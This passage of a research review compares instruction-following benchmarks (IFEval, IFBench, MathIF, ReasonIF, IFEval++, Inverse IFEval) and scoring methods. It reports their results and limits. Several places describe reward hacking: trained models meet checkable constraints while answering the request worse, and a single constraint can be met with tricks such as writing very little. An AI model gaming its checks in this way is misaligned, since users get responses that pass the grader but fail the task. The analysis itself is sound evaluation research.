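Much larger models did poorly too, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both strong models at the time, scoring below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models strongly overfit to IFEval's constraints, meaning that they learned to follow those 25 types but not constraints in general.

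The gap alone can't establish this, because the IFBench constraints are harder as well as newer. After DPO, Tülu met 45.3% of IFBench's counting constraints but only 7.0% of those on the choice and order of words. It had trained on neither group, so novelty can't explain the difference. Comparing models gives somewhat better evidence. Tülu 3 8B beat Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 7.7 points on IFEval but was 2.4 points behind it on IFBench. With only 300 prompts, that second difference is too small to rank the models. But Tülu's lead disappeared, as one would expect if the lead came partly from practice on IFEval's types.

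A firmer answer would need a ceiling like the one Wang and colleagues used for tasks, which here would be the score of a model trained directly on the 58 types. If that model scored 90, most of the gap would come from lack of training on those types, and if it scored 40, most would come from their difficulty. Pyatkin and colleagues did not train such a model, but their other experiments show how far training on some types helps with others.

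### Whether practice carries over to new types

They trained several models with RLVR on prompts that combined constraint types from IFEval and IFTrain. The reward grew with the number of constraints met. The base models have no scores from before training because they lacked the chat format that the tests require.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
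| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2, base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |

(The paper's introduction gives 45.9 as Tülu's IFBench score after training, but in the results tables that is the score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.)

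Training on some types of constraint improves performance on others. The three tuned models gained between 14.6 and 27.9 points on IFBench, though they had trained on almost none of its types. But the transfer is incomplete. Tülu eliminated 59% of its failures on IFEval, where it had trained on every type, compared with 26% on IFBench.

Some of the IFBench gain probably comes from the related types. Tülu improved most on constraints about words, from 7.0% to 48.1%, which include the keyword positions, repeated words and palindromes that also appear in IFTrain. It improved much less on counting, from 45.3% to 53.1%. Pyatkin and colleagues don't report scores for each type, so readers can't work out how much of the gain would remain without the related types.

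#### Which types to train on

Pyatkin and colleagues tested whether training on IFEval's constraint types helps models follow new ones by training on IFTrain plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of the IFEval types. Adding all 25 gave the best IFEval score, but the number of types added had less effect on IFBench scores. A developer who measured only IFEval scores would therefore overestimate how much the added types taught the model about following constraints in general.

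They also removed one group of IFEval types at a time. Only removing the length or keyword group made a large difference, and removing the format group hardly mattered. This may reflect the starting model more than which skills transfer. Before training, Tülu already met 94.2% of the format constraints, so it had little left to learn about them, but it met only 79.3% of the keyword constraints and 68.6% of the length constraints. Letter case fits this explanation less well, since Tülu started at 82.9% there and removing that group still had little effect. The reported scores also cover all of IFEval. A separate score for each removed group would show directly whether the model could follow those constraints without training on them.

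The experiment on value ranges used only types of constraint that the model had been trained on. Its results support training on varied values but can't predict how well the model would follow a new type of constraint.

#### How many constraints to combine

Another experiment varied the maximum number of constraints per training prompt from one to six. A maximum of five or six worked better than a maximum of three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. This may be because a model can meet a single constraint with a fixed trick, such as writing very little, but most such tricks fail when it has to meet five constraints at once.

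Training on rewrites had a less predictable effect. After single-turn training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 on the single-turn version of IFBench and 71.7 on the multi-turn version. Much of the single-turn test's difficulty therefore seems to come from having to write an answer and meet the constraint at the same time. Training only on multi-turn prompts lowered the scores to 34.7 and 68.6, but training on a mixture of both raised them to 54.8 and 72.9.

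#### DPO or reinforcement learning

A checking program can also produce data for DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models respond to the training prompts, then paired a response that met every constraint with one that missed at least one. They trained on the same prompts with DPO and with RLVR:

| Starting model | Method | IFEval | IFBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu after SFT | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
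| Tülu after SFT | RLVR | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu after DPO | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| Tülu after DPO | RLVR | 89.7 | 30.6 |

RLVR scored higher than DPO in all four comparisons, but its lead was 9 or 10 points on the practised types and only 1.3 to 3.4 points on the new ones. A score of 30% on 300 prompts has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the results on IFBench barely separate the methods. DPO was also handicapped by a shortage of good responses to hard prompts. Even the best of the five models met every constraint for only 26% of the prompts, and the models tended to succeed on the same easy ones. Of the fully correct responses, 54% were to prompts with one constraint and 2% to prompts with five. RLVR doesn't need a good response from another model, so it can use a hard prompt as soon as the model being trained occasionally gets it right.

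#### Base or tuned models

The Llama and Qwen base models ended up about eight to ten points ahead of the tuned Tülu and Qwen models on IFBench, but slightly behind them on IFEval. The base models also had a prompt format that made them reason before answering, with up to 10,240 tokens to do so instead of the standard 2,048. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the IFBench lead to this reasoning, but earlier tuning might also make a model less able to learn new types of constraint. Separating the two explanations would require training a base model without reasoning and a tuned model with it.

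The trained Qwen base model is also a poor assistant. It scored only 15.3 on GSM8K and 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, so its 53.7 on IFBench reflects skill at following constraints rather than general ability.

Training on an unrelated task is a useful control. Wei, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on mathematics, with rewards for correct final answers and no practice on constraints. Its average success rate still rose by 6.5 points on IFEval and 3.2 points on IFBench. Some of the improvement in a base model can therefore come from any training that makes its responses more orderly. However, the share of IFEval prompts that the model passed at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points.

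### Familiar constraints in mathematics and in reasoning

IFBench tests new types of constraint on ordinary requests. Two other tests instead put familiar types in settings where a model may not have practised them. Both evaluate reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu et al., 2025) presents MathIF, which adds constraints to 420 mathematics problems, from primary school to competition level. Many of its 15 constraint types are close to IFEval's, such as avoiding commas or ending with a fixed phrase. Equal numbers of prompts have one, two and three constraints. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint in 50.7% of the prompts. This share is low partly because so many prompts have several constraints. On average, the model met 67.1% of the constraints in a prompt.

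Adding constraints also lowered most models' accuracy on the mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B, for example, solved 71.4% of them without constraints and 64.3% with them. Model size was a poor predictor of how well a model followed the constraints. Qwen3-4B followed them slightly more often than a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on its own reasoning texts.

Fu and colleagues suspected that long reasoning puts too much distance between the constraint and the answer. Models did follow constraints less often when they reasoned for longer, but harder problems also lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers tested length directly. They extended a small model's reasoning by adding "Wait" each time it was about to end, and the model met fewer constraints the longer it continued. They then tried repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, this raised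 the share of prompts with every constraint met from 43.8% to 59.3%, while correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. With a reminder, the model could evidently follow many of the constraints it had been missing, so a low score on MathIF doesn't necessarily mean that a model can't generalise to mathematics.

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, applied constraints to models' reasoning traces. They combined 300 questions with six types of constraint: a specified language, a word limit, a closing disclaimer, JSON format, capital letters only and no commas. Six open models followed the constraint in 15.6% of their reasoning traces on average, compared with 57.3% when it applied to reasoning written in the visible response. Qwen3-235B had the best score for responses, 78.7%, but followed the constraint in only 25.0% of its reasoning traces.

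Even these low scores include some accidental successes. English was the required language in 14 of the 52 language prompts, so a model that always reasoned in English would pass 27% of them without following the instruction. Kwon and colleagues allowed for such accidents by choosing word limits that about a fifth of GPT-OSS-120B's workings would have met anyway, so a score near 20% suggests that the model ignored the limit. Accidental success is very unlikely when the working must be in JSON or entirely in capitals, and no model ever produced either.

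Kwon and colleagues rewrote GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning to obey the constraints, and fine-tuning the model on 238 rewritten examples raised its score from 11% to 27%. More training raised it to 44%, but accuracy on the questions fell from 77% to 68%. The training used the same six types of constraint as the test, so the result shows that a model can learn to control its reasoning but doesn't show whether it would follow a new type of constraint in that reasoning.

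Wei, Su and colleagues tested whether training on IFTrain carries over to both settings. They also counted how often a response was correct and followed the instructions, because separate averages don't show whether a model does both on the same problem.

| Qwen3-8B-Base | Correct | Constraints followed | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathIF, before training | 35.9% | 25.0% | 9.4% |
| MathIF, after IFTrain | 37.7% | 43.1% | 14.8% |
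| ReasonIF, before training | 46.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% |
| ReasonIF, after IFTrain | 43.8% | 39.1% | 17.1% |

The model learned to follow constraints in settings it was not trained on, but an 18-point gain in following constraints on MathIF produced only about five more useful responses per hundred. These figures come from one training run, so the exact sizes of the gains could differ in another.

### Scores in 2026

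IFBench scores have risen quickly. In late 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. Artificial Analysis runs 294 of the questions five times each, so its figures aren't exactly comparable with those of Pyatkin and colleagues. The 0.4-point lead amounts to about one of the 294 questions.

Some strong models are well behind. Ai2 (2026), the institute that developed IFBench, published these scores from the leaderboard in May:

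| Model | IFBench |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3–58.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7's low score doesn't come from general weakness, since the model was near the top of Artificial Analysis's general index of ability at the time. Some models may prioritize the request when a constraint would spoil the answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models that met more of IFBench's constraints tended to answer the underlying request less well. A higher place on the leaderboard therefore doesn't always indicate a better assistant.

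Ai2 wrote in May that IFBench had not saturated, meaning that its scores still distinguished between models. Five weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from the index "due to saturation", but still runs it on new models. Both descriptions were partly right, since the leading models scored almost the same but a gap of more than 20 points remained between model families.

Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and larger model than Tülu 3 8B, scores much higher on both IFEval and IFBench, but it still does much worse on IFBench than on IFEval. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists it at 95.0% on IFEval and 76.5% on IFBench. The difference is 18.5 points, compared with 53.5 for Tülu 3 8B. But scores near 100% leave little room for a gap, so failure rates are a useful second comparison. Tülu failed about four times as often on IFBench as on IFEval, and Qwen3.5-27B fails nearly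 five times as often.

These scores are also now weak evidence of how well models follow unseen types. The IFBench constraints, their checking programs and the IFTrain data have been public since 2025, and developers report IFBench results in their technical reports. A model released in 2026 may have been trained on these types as thoroughly as earlier models were on IFEval's. An evaluator who wants to test generalisation now would have to write new types and keep them private.

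### Whether checkable constraints are too contrived

Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints may seem unnatural. Few people need, for example, a paragraph in which every word has a prime number of letters. The researchers also acknowledge that many real constraints, such as a request for a polite tone, are hard to check. Developers who train for these tests may be improving a skill that users rarely need.

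Ai2 replies that each constraint may look arbitrary, but together they resemble a common situation in which a user wants several things at once and one omission ruins the answer. This describes IFBench poorly, since 256 of its 300 prompts have only one constraint. A better defence is that the strangeness is useful. A model can satisfy a request for three bullet points just because many responses in its training data look like that. Models don't normally restrict themselves to words of prime length, so one that does so when asked has probably used the instruction.

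That defence works for odd values and odd types, but not for everything these tests leave out. *LIFT* (2026) notes that the constraints in IFEval and IFBench apply to the whole response, whereas a user might want only the introduction kept short. It adds constraints that apply to one part of a response, and constraints on what the response must contain. A program can count the sentences in a summary, but checking whether the summary mentions the main risk usually takes a human or a model judge.

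The objection also raises an empirical question, which is whether practice on checkable constraints improves performance on ordinary ones. Yoon and colleagues used RLVR to train five models, or versions of models, on the IFEval and IFTrain types. They then tested the models on three benchmarks that grade responses against written criteria, many of which no simple program could check. The trained models beat their starting points in only 14 of 45 comparisons. Four of the five improved on the measure closest to the training, which concerns format, but on the other measures they improved in just 10 of 40 comparisons. The models had become better at constraints like those in training, and often worse at the rest of what users ask for. A developer can't rely on IFBench to detect this decline, because its checking programs give a response full marks for meeting the constraint even if it barely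 answers the request.

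## Changing the wording, the format and the expected convention

An evaluator can also reword a request while keeping the task and its constraints the same, to test whether the model depends on a particular phrasing. These tests take little extra work because they reuse existing items and scoring.

### Running a rewording test

1. Ask people who haven't seen the training templates to write the request in their own words.
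2. Have other people check that each version asks for the same thing, and drop any that doesn't.
3. Run every wording on every item, with the same settings and scoring. Run one wording twice to see how much scores vary by chance.
4. Report the mean, the score under the worst wording, and the share of items that the model gets right under every wording.

With *n* items and *k* wordings, let c(i, w) be 1 if the model gets item *i* right under wording *w*, and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

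mean = Σᵢ Σ_w c(i, w) / (n × k)

worst wording = the lowest value, over all wordings, of Σᵢ c(i, w) / n

consistency = Σᵢ [c(i, 1) × c(i, 2) × … × c(i, k)] / n

Suppose three models each summarise ten letters under five wordings. The invented figures are the number of summaries with exactly two sentences:

| Wording | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Summarise this letter in two sentences." | 8 | 8 | 9 |
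| "What's the gist of this? Two sentences, please." | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| "In two sentences, tell me what the writer wants." | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| "I need a two-sentence version of this letter." | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| "Sum this up. Your summary should run to two sentences." | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| **Mean** | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| **Worst wording** | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| **Right under all five** | 80% | 0% | 40% |

Model A fails on the same two letters under every wording, so its problem is those letters. Model B fails on a different pair under each wording, and each letter has at least one wording on which the model fails. Model C has trouble with one wording. All three have the same mean score, and A and B also have the same worst-wording score.

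Consistency can only fall or stay the same as the evaluator adds wordings, so a figure based on four wordings isn't comparable with one based on ten.

### What new wordings cost the early models

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had 36 graduate students in language processing write 319 instructions for more than 80 tasks. They compared these with instructions taken from the training collections of Flan-T5, Alpaca and T0, three families of tuned models:

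| Model | Average score, wordings seen in training | Average score, new wordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| Flan-T5 XXL, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 |

The paper's introduction reports an average drop of 6.9 points for Flan-T5 XXL, but the results table gives 2.2. The table's average drop over the five models is 3.8 points.

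Some effects were larger than the averages show. On one group of question-answering tasks, Flan-T5 XXL's mean score fell by only 3.4 points, but the standard deviation between wordings rose from 1.8 to 8.5. Alpaca 7B's score for sorting texts into several categories fell from 32.1 to 16.4. On seven datasets, Flan-T5 XXL did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one, provided that both called for the same form of answer.

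Scores on MMLU hardly changed. Sun and colleagues found that the new MMLU instructions produced internal representations close to those of the trained instructions, so the new wordings were not very different. A reworded test will be easier if its writer has seen the templates or thinks of the task in the same terms as the people who wrote them.

A later version of *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* added writing tasks. On CNN/DM, a news-summary dataset, new wordings of the instruction lowered the smaller Flan-T5's score by about a fifth, from 41.5 to 32.3, even though the model had been trained on that dataset.

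### Rewording IFEval

More recent models lose less accuracy, at least on average. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) rewrote IFEval's prompts to separate the task from the constraints, and its baseline model's prompt-level accuracy fell from 74.4% to 73.5%. *RAIN-Merging* (2026), which combines a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one, used GPT-4o to write three paraphrases of each of 200 prompts. The combined model's accuracy on the paraphrases was 1.01 times its accuracy on the originals. Neither result rules out the behaviour of model B above, because both compare averages.

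*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* measured consistency directly. Its benchmark, IFEval++, adds nine variants of each of the 541 prompts. Three reword the prompt, three add a harmless, unscored constraint, and three change a constraint's value or the task. Its reliable@k metric gives credit for a group of *k* prompts only if the model passes all of them.

| Model | Original prompt | Original and three rewordings | All ten versions |
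| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 22.2% |

If GPT-5 passed each wording with an independent probability of 95.9%, it would pass all four for 84.6% of the prompts. It actually passes all four for 90.4%, so its failures tend to cluster within particular prompts, as model A's do. Rewording alone lowers the strongest models' scores by only three to six points, and the paper's headline drops of up to 61.8% come largely from the other variants. Those variants change the task slightly, which can make it harder as well as new.

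A language model wrote the variants, and a second one with access to the grading code checked them. In a trial, this checker caught 898 of 900 prompts with deliberate errors. It can confirm that the program still grades the prompt fairly, but it can't make the wordings as varied as real users' requests. Model-written paraphrases may stay close to the phrasing that models handle best.

Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on further variants of IFEval's prompts made it more consistent, raising its all-ten score above 45%, while fine-tuning on Alpaca's general instructions slightly lowered the score. But the IFEval variants came from the same 541 original prompts as the test, and the researchers removed only exact matches, so the gain could be specific to those prompts.

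### Rewording the constraint itself

Larger effects appear when the rewording targets a single hard constraint. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked 100 short questions and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Only the sentence stating the limit changed. These are averages for eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5:

| Wording of the limit | Answers of the right length |
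| --- | --- |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Your answer should have no length other than N words." | 36.9% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |
| "Use no word count except N." | 18.7% |

The fourth and sixth rows come from a second run. The first wording scored 49.2% in that run, almost the same as in the first run, which shows that chance explains little of the difference between the rows.

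The phrase "do not fail to" did no harm, so negative phrasing isn't the whole cause. In a separate comparison of nine models, the score was 36.7% with the wording "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" and 54.9% with the plain version. This is perhaps the most worrying result, because a user might easily write that sentence.

The wording also changed which model came first. Claude Opus 4.8 led under the plain wording but fell to fifth under "Use no word count except N", where Claude Sonnet 4.6 led. Of the pairs of models that had a clear order under both wordings, 24.1% swapped places. A leaderboard that uses one template per constraint type therefore partly ranks models by how well that template suits them.

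The effect of wording depends on the constraint. When the answer had to include a keyword exactly once, six models succeeded 77.4% of the time with a direct request and 44.3% with an "avoid" version. When the answer had to be 8 to 12 words long, the gap was only 8.8 points. When the answer had to be strict JSON, the "avoid" version did best, at 20.6% against 13.1%. Because the hardest phrasing varies, an evaluator can't assume that one awkward wording covers the worst case.

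Five people rated the word-count instructions, and for every wording, at least 90% of their judgements were that it required exactly N words. These ratings don't show how likely people are to write such sentences, which the researchers composed themselves to cover a range of constructions. The worst score depends on how odd a sentence the evaluator includes, which is why Zhan and colleagues advise against ranking models by it. GPT-5.5 ran with its reasoning turned off. In the IFEval++ experiments, more reasoning usually made models more consistent, so the gaps may be smaller for assistants that reason before answering.

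### Whether rigid scoring exaggerates the problem

A new wording can change the form of an answer without making it wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the wording and details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's scores ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. These results used likelihood scoring, which takes the listed answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. When Gemma 2 instead wrote its answer and a model judge compared it with the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation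 between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

This is strong evidence about averages and rankings, but weaker evidence about consistency. Human markers checked 300 questions and found that 73% had the same result, right or wrong, under all 12 templates. For the other 27%, the result changed with the template, and this share ranged from 12% on short factual questions to 48% on graduate-level science. The argument also doesn't carry over easily to word limits, because counting words doesn't depend on recognising synonyms.

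Lim and Lim (2026), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 tuned models multiple-choice questions and told them to reply with only the label of the right option. The labels were letters, numbers or Roman numerals, and a reply counted as correct only if it matched the right label exactly. Average accuracy on MMLU was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 80.6% with numbers to 8.4% with Roman numerals.

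The models hadn't forgotten the answers, so Lim and Lim also counted how often the models replied with a permitted label, right or wrong. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, they did so 98.8% of the time with numbers, 51.2% with letters and 44.1% with Roman numerals. Many of the other replies were numbers, such as "2" instead of "B". Lim and Lim also ran a test in which they deleted the text of the options and left only the labels. A model that picks a permitted label at random should then score about 25% on MMLU. The average was 23.3% with numbers but 13.9% with letters, so many of the replies with letters must have been refusals or labels that weren't on the list.

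If a model answers "2" when the instruction asked for "II", a judge should accept the answer in a test of knowledge but mark it wrong in a test of instruction following, because the label was the instruction. Evaluators can cover both cases by reporting accuracy separately from the share of answers that use a permitted label. The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. All the models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, the largest answered only 5% of the questions, and exact matching also rejects a reply such as "B." with a full stop.

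In ten comparisons with base models on MMLU-Pro, instruction tuning raised average accuracy in nine but reduced the differences between label styles in only five.

### From templates to people's own instructions

Developers often generate training instructions from templates, so the wording changes more at deployment than in any paraphrase test. In *From Templates to Natural Language*, Kranti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) measured this change on a task in which the model writes code to place coloured parts on an 8-by-8 grid. Each target arrangement has two sets of instructions, one generated from a template and one written by people. The template version gives the row and column of every part, while a person might write "Add a blue washer below the right side of the bridge."

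The researchers trained seven models only on template instructions, then tested them on the human ones. A simulator ran the code and checked whether the parts ended up in the right places. Unlike "simple" boards, "regular" boards have repeated arrangements. The last two columns are for a different task, tidying household objects from the benchmark's "unseen" set.

| Model | Simple, before | Simple, after | Regular, before | Regular, after | Household, before | Household, after |
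| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 78% | 7% | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 14% | 48% | 20% | 23% | 82% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7% | 59% | 0% | 25% | 55% | 0% |
| People | 98% | 76% | – | – | – | – |

(For people, the two figures are their scores on simple and regular boards.)

Training on template instructions clearly improved performance on human-written ones for simple boards. Some of that gain may come from learning the required code format, since two other models scored zero before training. On regular boards, the trained models stayed far below the human score. Kranti and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because a phrase like "the bridge" could refer to any of several identical parts. The template instructions are never ambiguous in this way, so training on them gave the models no practice in working out which part is meant.

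People also did worse on regular boards, at 76%, which suggests that some of the human instructions were unclear to people as well as models. The human score therefore serves the same purpose as annotators' checks on meaning in a paraphrase test. Without it, a reader would attribute the whole shortfall to the models.

The training also narrowed Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which gained 52 points on simple boards but lost everything it could do with household objects.

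### Separating scores by output format

When a new instruction changes both the phrasing and the required output, separate scores for each format help locate the failure. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* uses 36 unseen instructions for describing a speaker's voice in several formats. The researchers ran each instruction on 32 recordings, giving 1,152 responses per model, and a model judge rated each response from 1 to 10 on how well it followed the instruction.

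| Model | Narrative | Named fields | Tags or lists | Very short commands | Playing a role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 7.26 | 3.34 | 4.12 | 6.39 | 7.47 |
| Voxtral-Small-24B | 5.43 | 7.68 | 7.30 | 3.46 | 5.82 |
| MOSS-Audio | 8.00 | 8.57 | 8.34 | 8.39 | 8.33 |
| SALMONN, before captioning training | 6.30 | 7.86 | 7.45 | 6.90 | 7.67 |
| SALMONN, after varied captioning training | 6.69 | 7.85 | 8.28 | 6.67 | 7.68 |

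Audio-Flamingo-3 and Voxtral-Small have opposite weaknesses, which a single average would hide. The two SALMONN rows show that training on varied narrative instructions mostly improved the model on the kinds of instruction it had practised. Its score on those rose from 7.50 to 8.62. On the unseen instructions, the average over the five formats rose by only 0.2 points, and the score for very short commands fell. One run of a single judge produced all these scores, so small differences between cells may not mean much.

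### Instructions that contradict training conventions

*Inverse IFEval* is a benchmark of requests that go against the conventions of SFT data. Experts wrote sample questions of eight kinds, and language models then generated about 20 candidates for each combination of kind and subject. Filters and expert reviewers removed the weak ones, leaving 1,012 items, half in English and half in Chinese. Model judges grade the answers, with the judge and its prompt chosen separately for each kind of question. After tuning, the judges matched human scores 98% of the time.

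These are the English scores, in per cent, of OpenAI's o3, its open model GPT-OSS-120B and the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B:

| Kind of instruction | Example | o3 | GPT-OSS | Qwen3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed question | Every option in a multiple-choice question is wrong, and the model should point this out | 56.7 | 65.9 | 34.8 |
| Deliberate flaws | Put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third | 88.4 | 68.2 | 35.7 |
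| Code without comments | Write a database command with no comments | 82.9 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| Unusual format | Give ten pieces of advice with no list and no paragraph breaks | 68.4 | 71.7 | 21.7 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | Get exactly five of ten easy questions right | 78.9 | 32.6 | 21.9 |
| Misleading resemblance | Answer a trivial question that looks like a classic calculation | 70.6 | 63.2 | 46.8 |
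| Changed instruction | Ignore the earlier questions in the prompt and answer only the last | 84.6 | 77.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual text | Answer from a passage that contains a false claim, without correcting it | 82.1 | 75.9 | 51.9 |
| **Overall** | | 75.7 | 64.6 | 40.3 |

o3 had the highest English score of the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier. Reasoning helped: the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 54.2%. The non-reasoning version ranked fifth on IFEval but fifteenth here, so success with ordinary constraints is a poor guide to success with these.

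#### Weak generalisation or a reasonable default

On one reading, these failures show weak generalisation. The instructions are explicit and mostly harmless, and some are ordinary, such as a request for advice without bullet points. The models can also usually comply. When *Inverse IFEval* took the best of 32 attempts, four of five models scored close to 90% or higher. But a user who gets one attempt sees the model follow its habit instead of the instruction.

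On the other reading, the habits are sensible defaults. Most people want correct spelling and true answers, and a model that treats an odd request as a possible mistake will often be right. The benchmark's builders don't claim that its requests are useful in practice, and compare them to the puzzles in an IQ test, which measure an ability without resembling daily life. A model that dropped every trained habit on demand also wouldn't be an improvement, because it should keep some of them whatever the instructions, such as refusing to help with dangerous requests.

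The scores for each kind of instruction favour the first reading for most of the benchmark. When asked for deliberately wrong answers, Qwen3-235B's reasoning version scored 58.4% in English and 94.6% in Chinese, although the two sets are translations of each other. A considered preference for the truth shouldn't depend on the language of the request. Doubao 1.6, a ByteDance model, answered all five questions correctly when the user had asked for only one right answer, without any sign of objecting.

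On flawed questions, however, the benchmark rewards a model for departing from the literal request. In one example, Claude 4 Opus worked out that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, noted that no option matched, and chose 45 grams. The model showed poor judgement, but it followed the question's implied instruction to pick one of the options. On counterfactual texts, a model loses credit if it corrects the error. The overall score therefore averages a test of when to challenge the user with several tests of when to obey. A developer could raise a model's score on one part by making it worse at another.

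If a model is asked for misspelled sentences but writes correct ones, it may have cautiously assumed that the request was a mistake. An evaluator can test this by giving the model a reason for the request, for example that the user needs the sentences for a proofreading exercise. If the model then complies, it had probably taken the original request for a mistake. If it still spells everything correctly, caution is no longer a good explanation.

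## Scoring the task as well as the constraints

A program can confirm that a summary has two sentences, but not that it tells the reader anything. Suppose a landlord writes that the rent will rise by £40 in March and that a plumber will repair the boiler on Friday. Three models respond to "Summarise this letter in two sentences":

- Model A: "This letter is from a landlord. It contains some news."
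- Model B: "The rent will rise by £40 in March. A plumber will repair the boiler on Friday."
- Model C: four careful sentences that cover the rent and the boiler, then offer advice on how to budget for the increase.

Evaluators have four main ways to score such responses, and each would treat the three summaries differently:

| Method | Likely result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program check | A and B pass, C fails | Ignores whether the response does the task |
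| Similarity to a human-written answer | B scores highest if the human answer is also short and factual | Marks down good answers that differ from the human one |
| Pairwise preference by a model judge | A loses to both, but C may beat B | Can reward length and style, and overlook a broken constraint |
| Rubric (a checklist for one prompt) with the items "two sentences", "mentions the rent" and "mentions the boiler" | A meets one item, B three, C two | Depends on a complete list and an accurate judge |

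Program checks require the fewest resources of the four. Human-written answers and good rubrics take skilled people's time, and a rubric usually needs a model judge as well.

### HREF: choosing a method by its agreement with people

An evaluator can find out which method to trust by comparing each one with human judgments. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, did this for 11 categories of task, including brainstorming, rewriting, summarising and fact checking:

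1. They collected 438 instructions, each with an answer written by a person.
2. For each instruction, they took responses from four models and paired each one with a response from Llama 3.1 405B, which made 1,752 pairs.
3. They picked two responses longer than Llama's and two shorter, so that a method couldn't do well just by favouring length.
4. Four people judged each pair without seeing the human-written answer.
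5. They ran every scoring method on the same pairs and compared the results with the people's choices, one category at a time.

The HREF paper describes a pool of 32 models, but Lambert and colleagues, who used HREF to test Tülu 3, report 16.

To measure agreement, let *m* be the method's choice for a pair and h₁ to h₄ the four people's choices. Each bracket below equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 if not:

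agreement = ¼ × Σⱼ [m = the majority choice of the three people other than person j]

Replacing *m* with hⱼ gives the agreement between people. These are the average rates, in per cent, for six of the categories:

| Category | Judge alone | Judge shown the human answer | Similarity to the human answer | Between people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brainstorming | 65.3 | 62.5 | 48.4 | 62.6 |
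| Summarising | 68.0 | 66.9 | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Questions about a given text | 64.8 | 73.0 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Reasoning over numbers | 66.8 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 74.3 |
| Open questions | 58.5 | 55.3 | 60.5 | 59.5 |
| Fact checking | 69.0 | 64.0 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| **All 11 categories** | 66.2 | 67.9 | 62.5 | 67.0 |

The judge is Llama 3.1 70B, which agreed with people more often than GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo did. The similarity method compares embeddings and picks the response closer to the human answer. Giving the judge a human answer helped most on tasks with a definite answer. It made the judge slightly worse on brainstorming, where many good responses look nothing like the human one.

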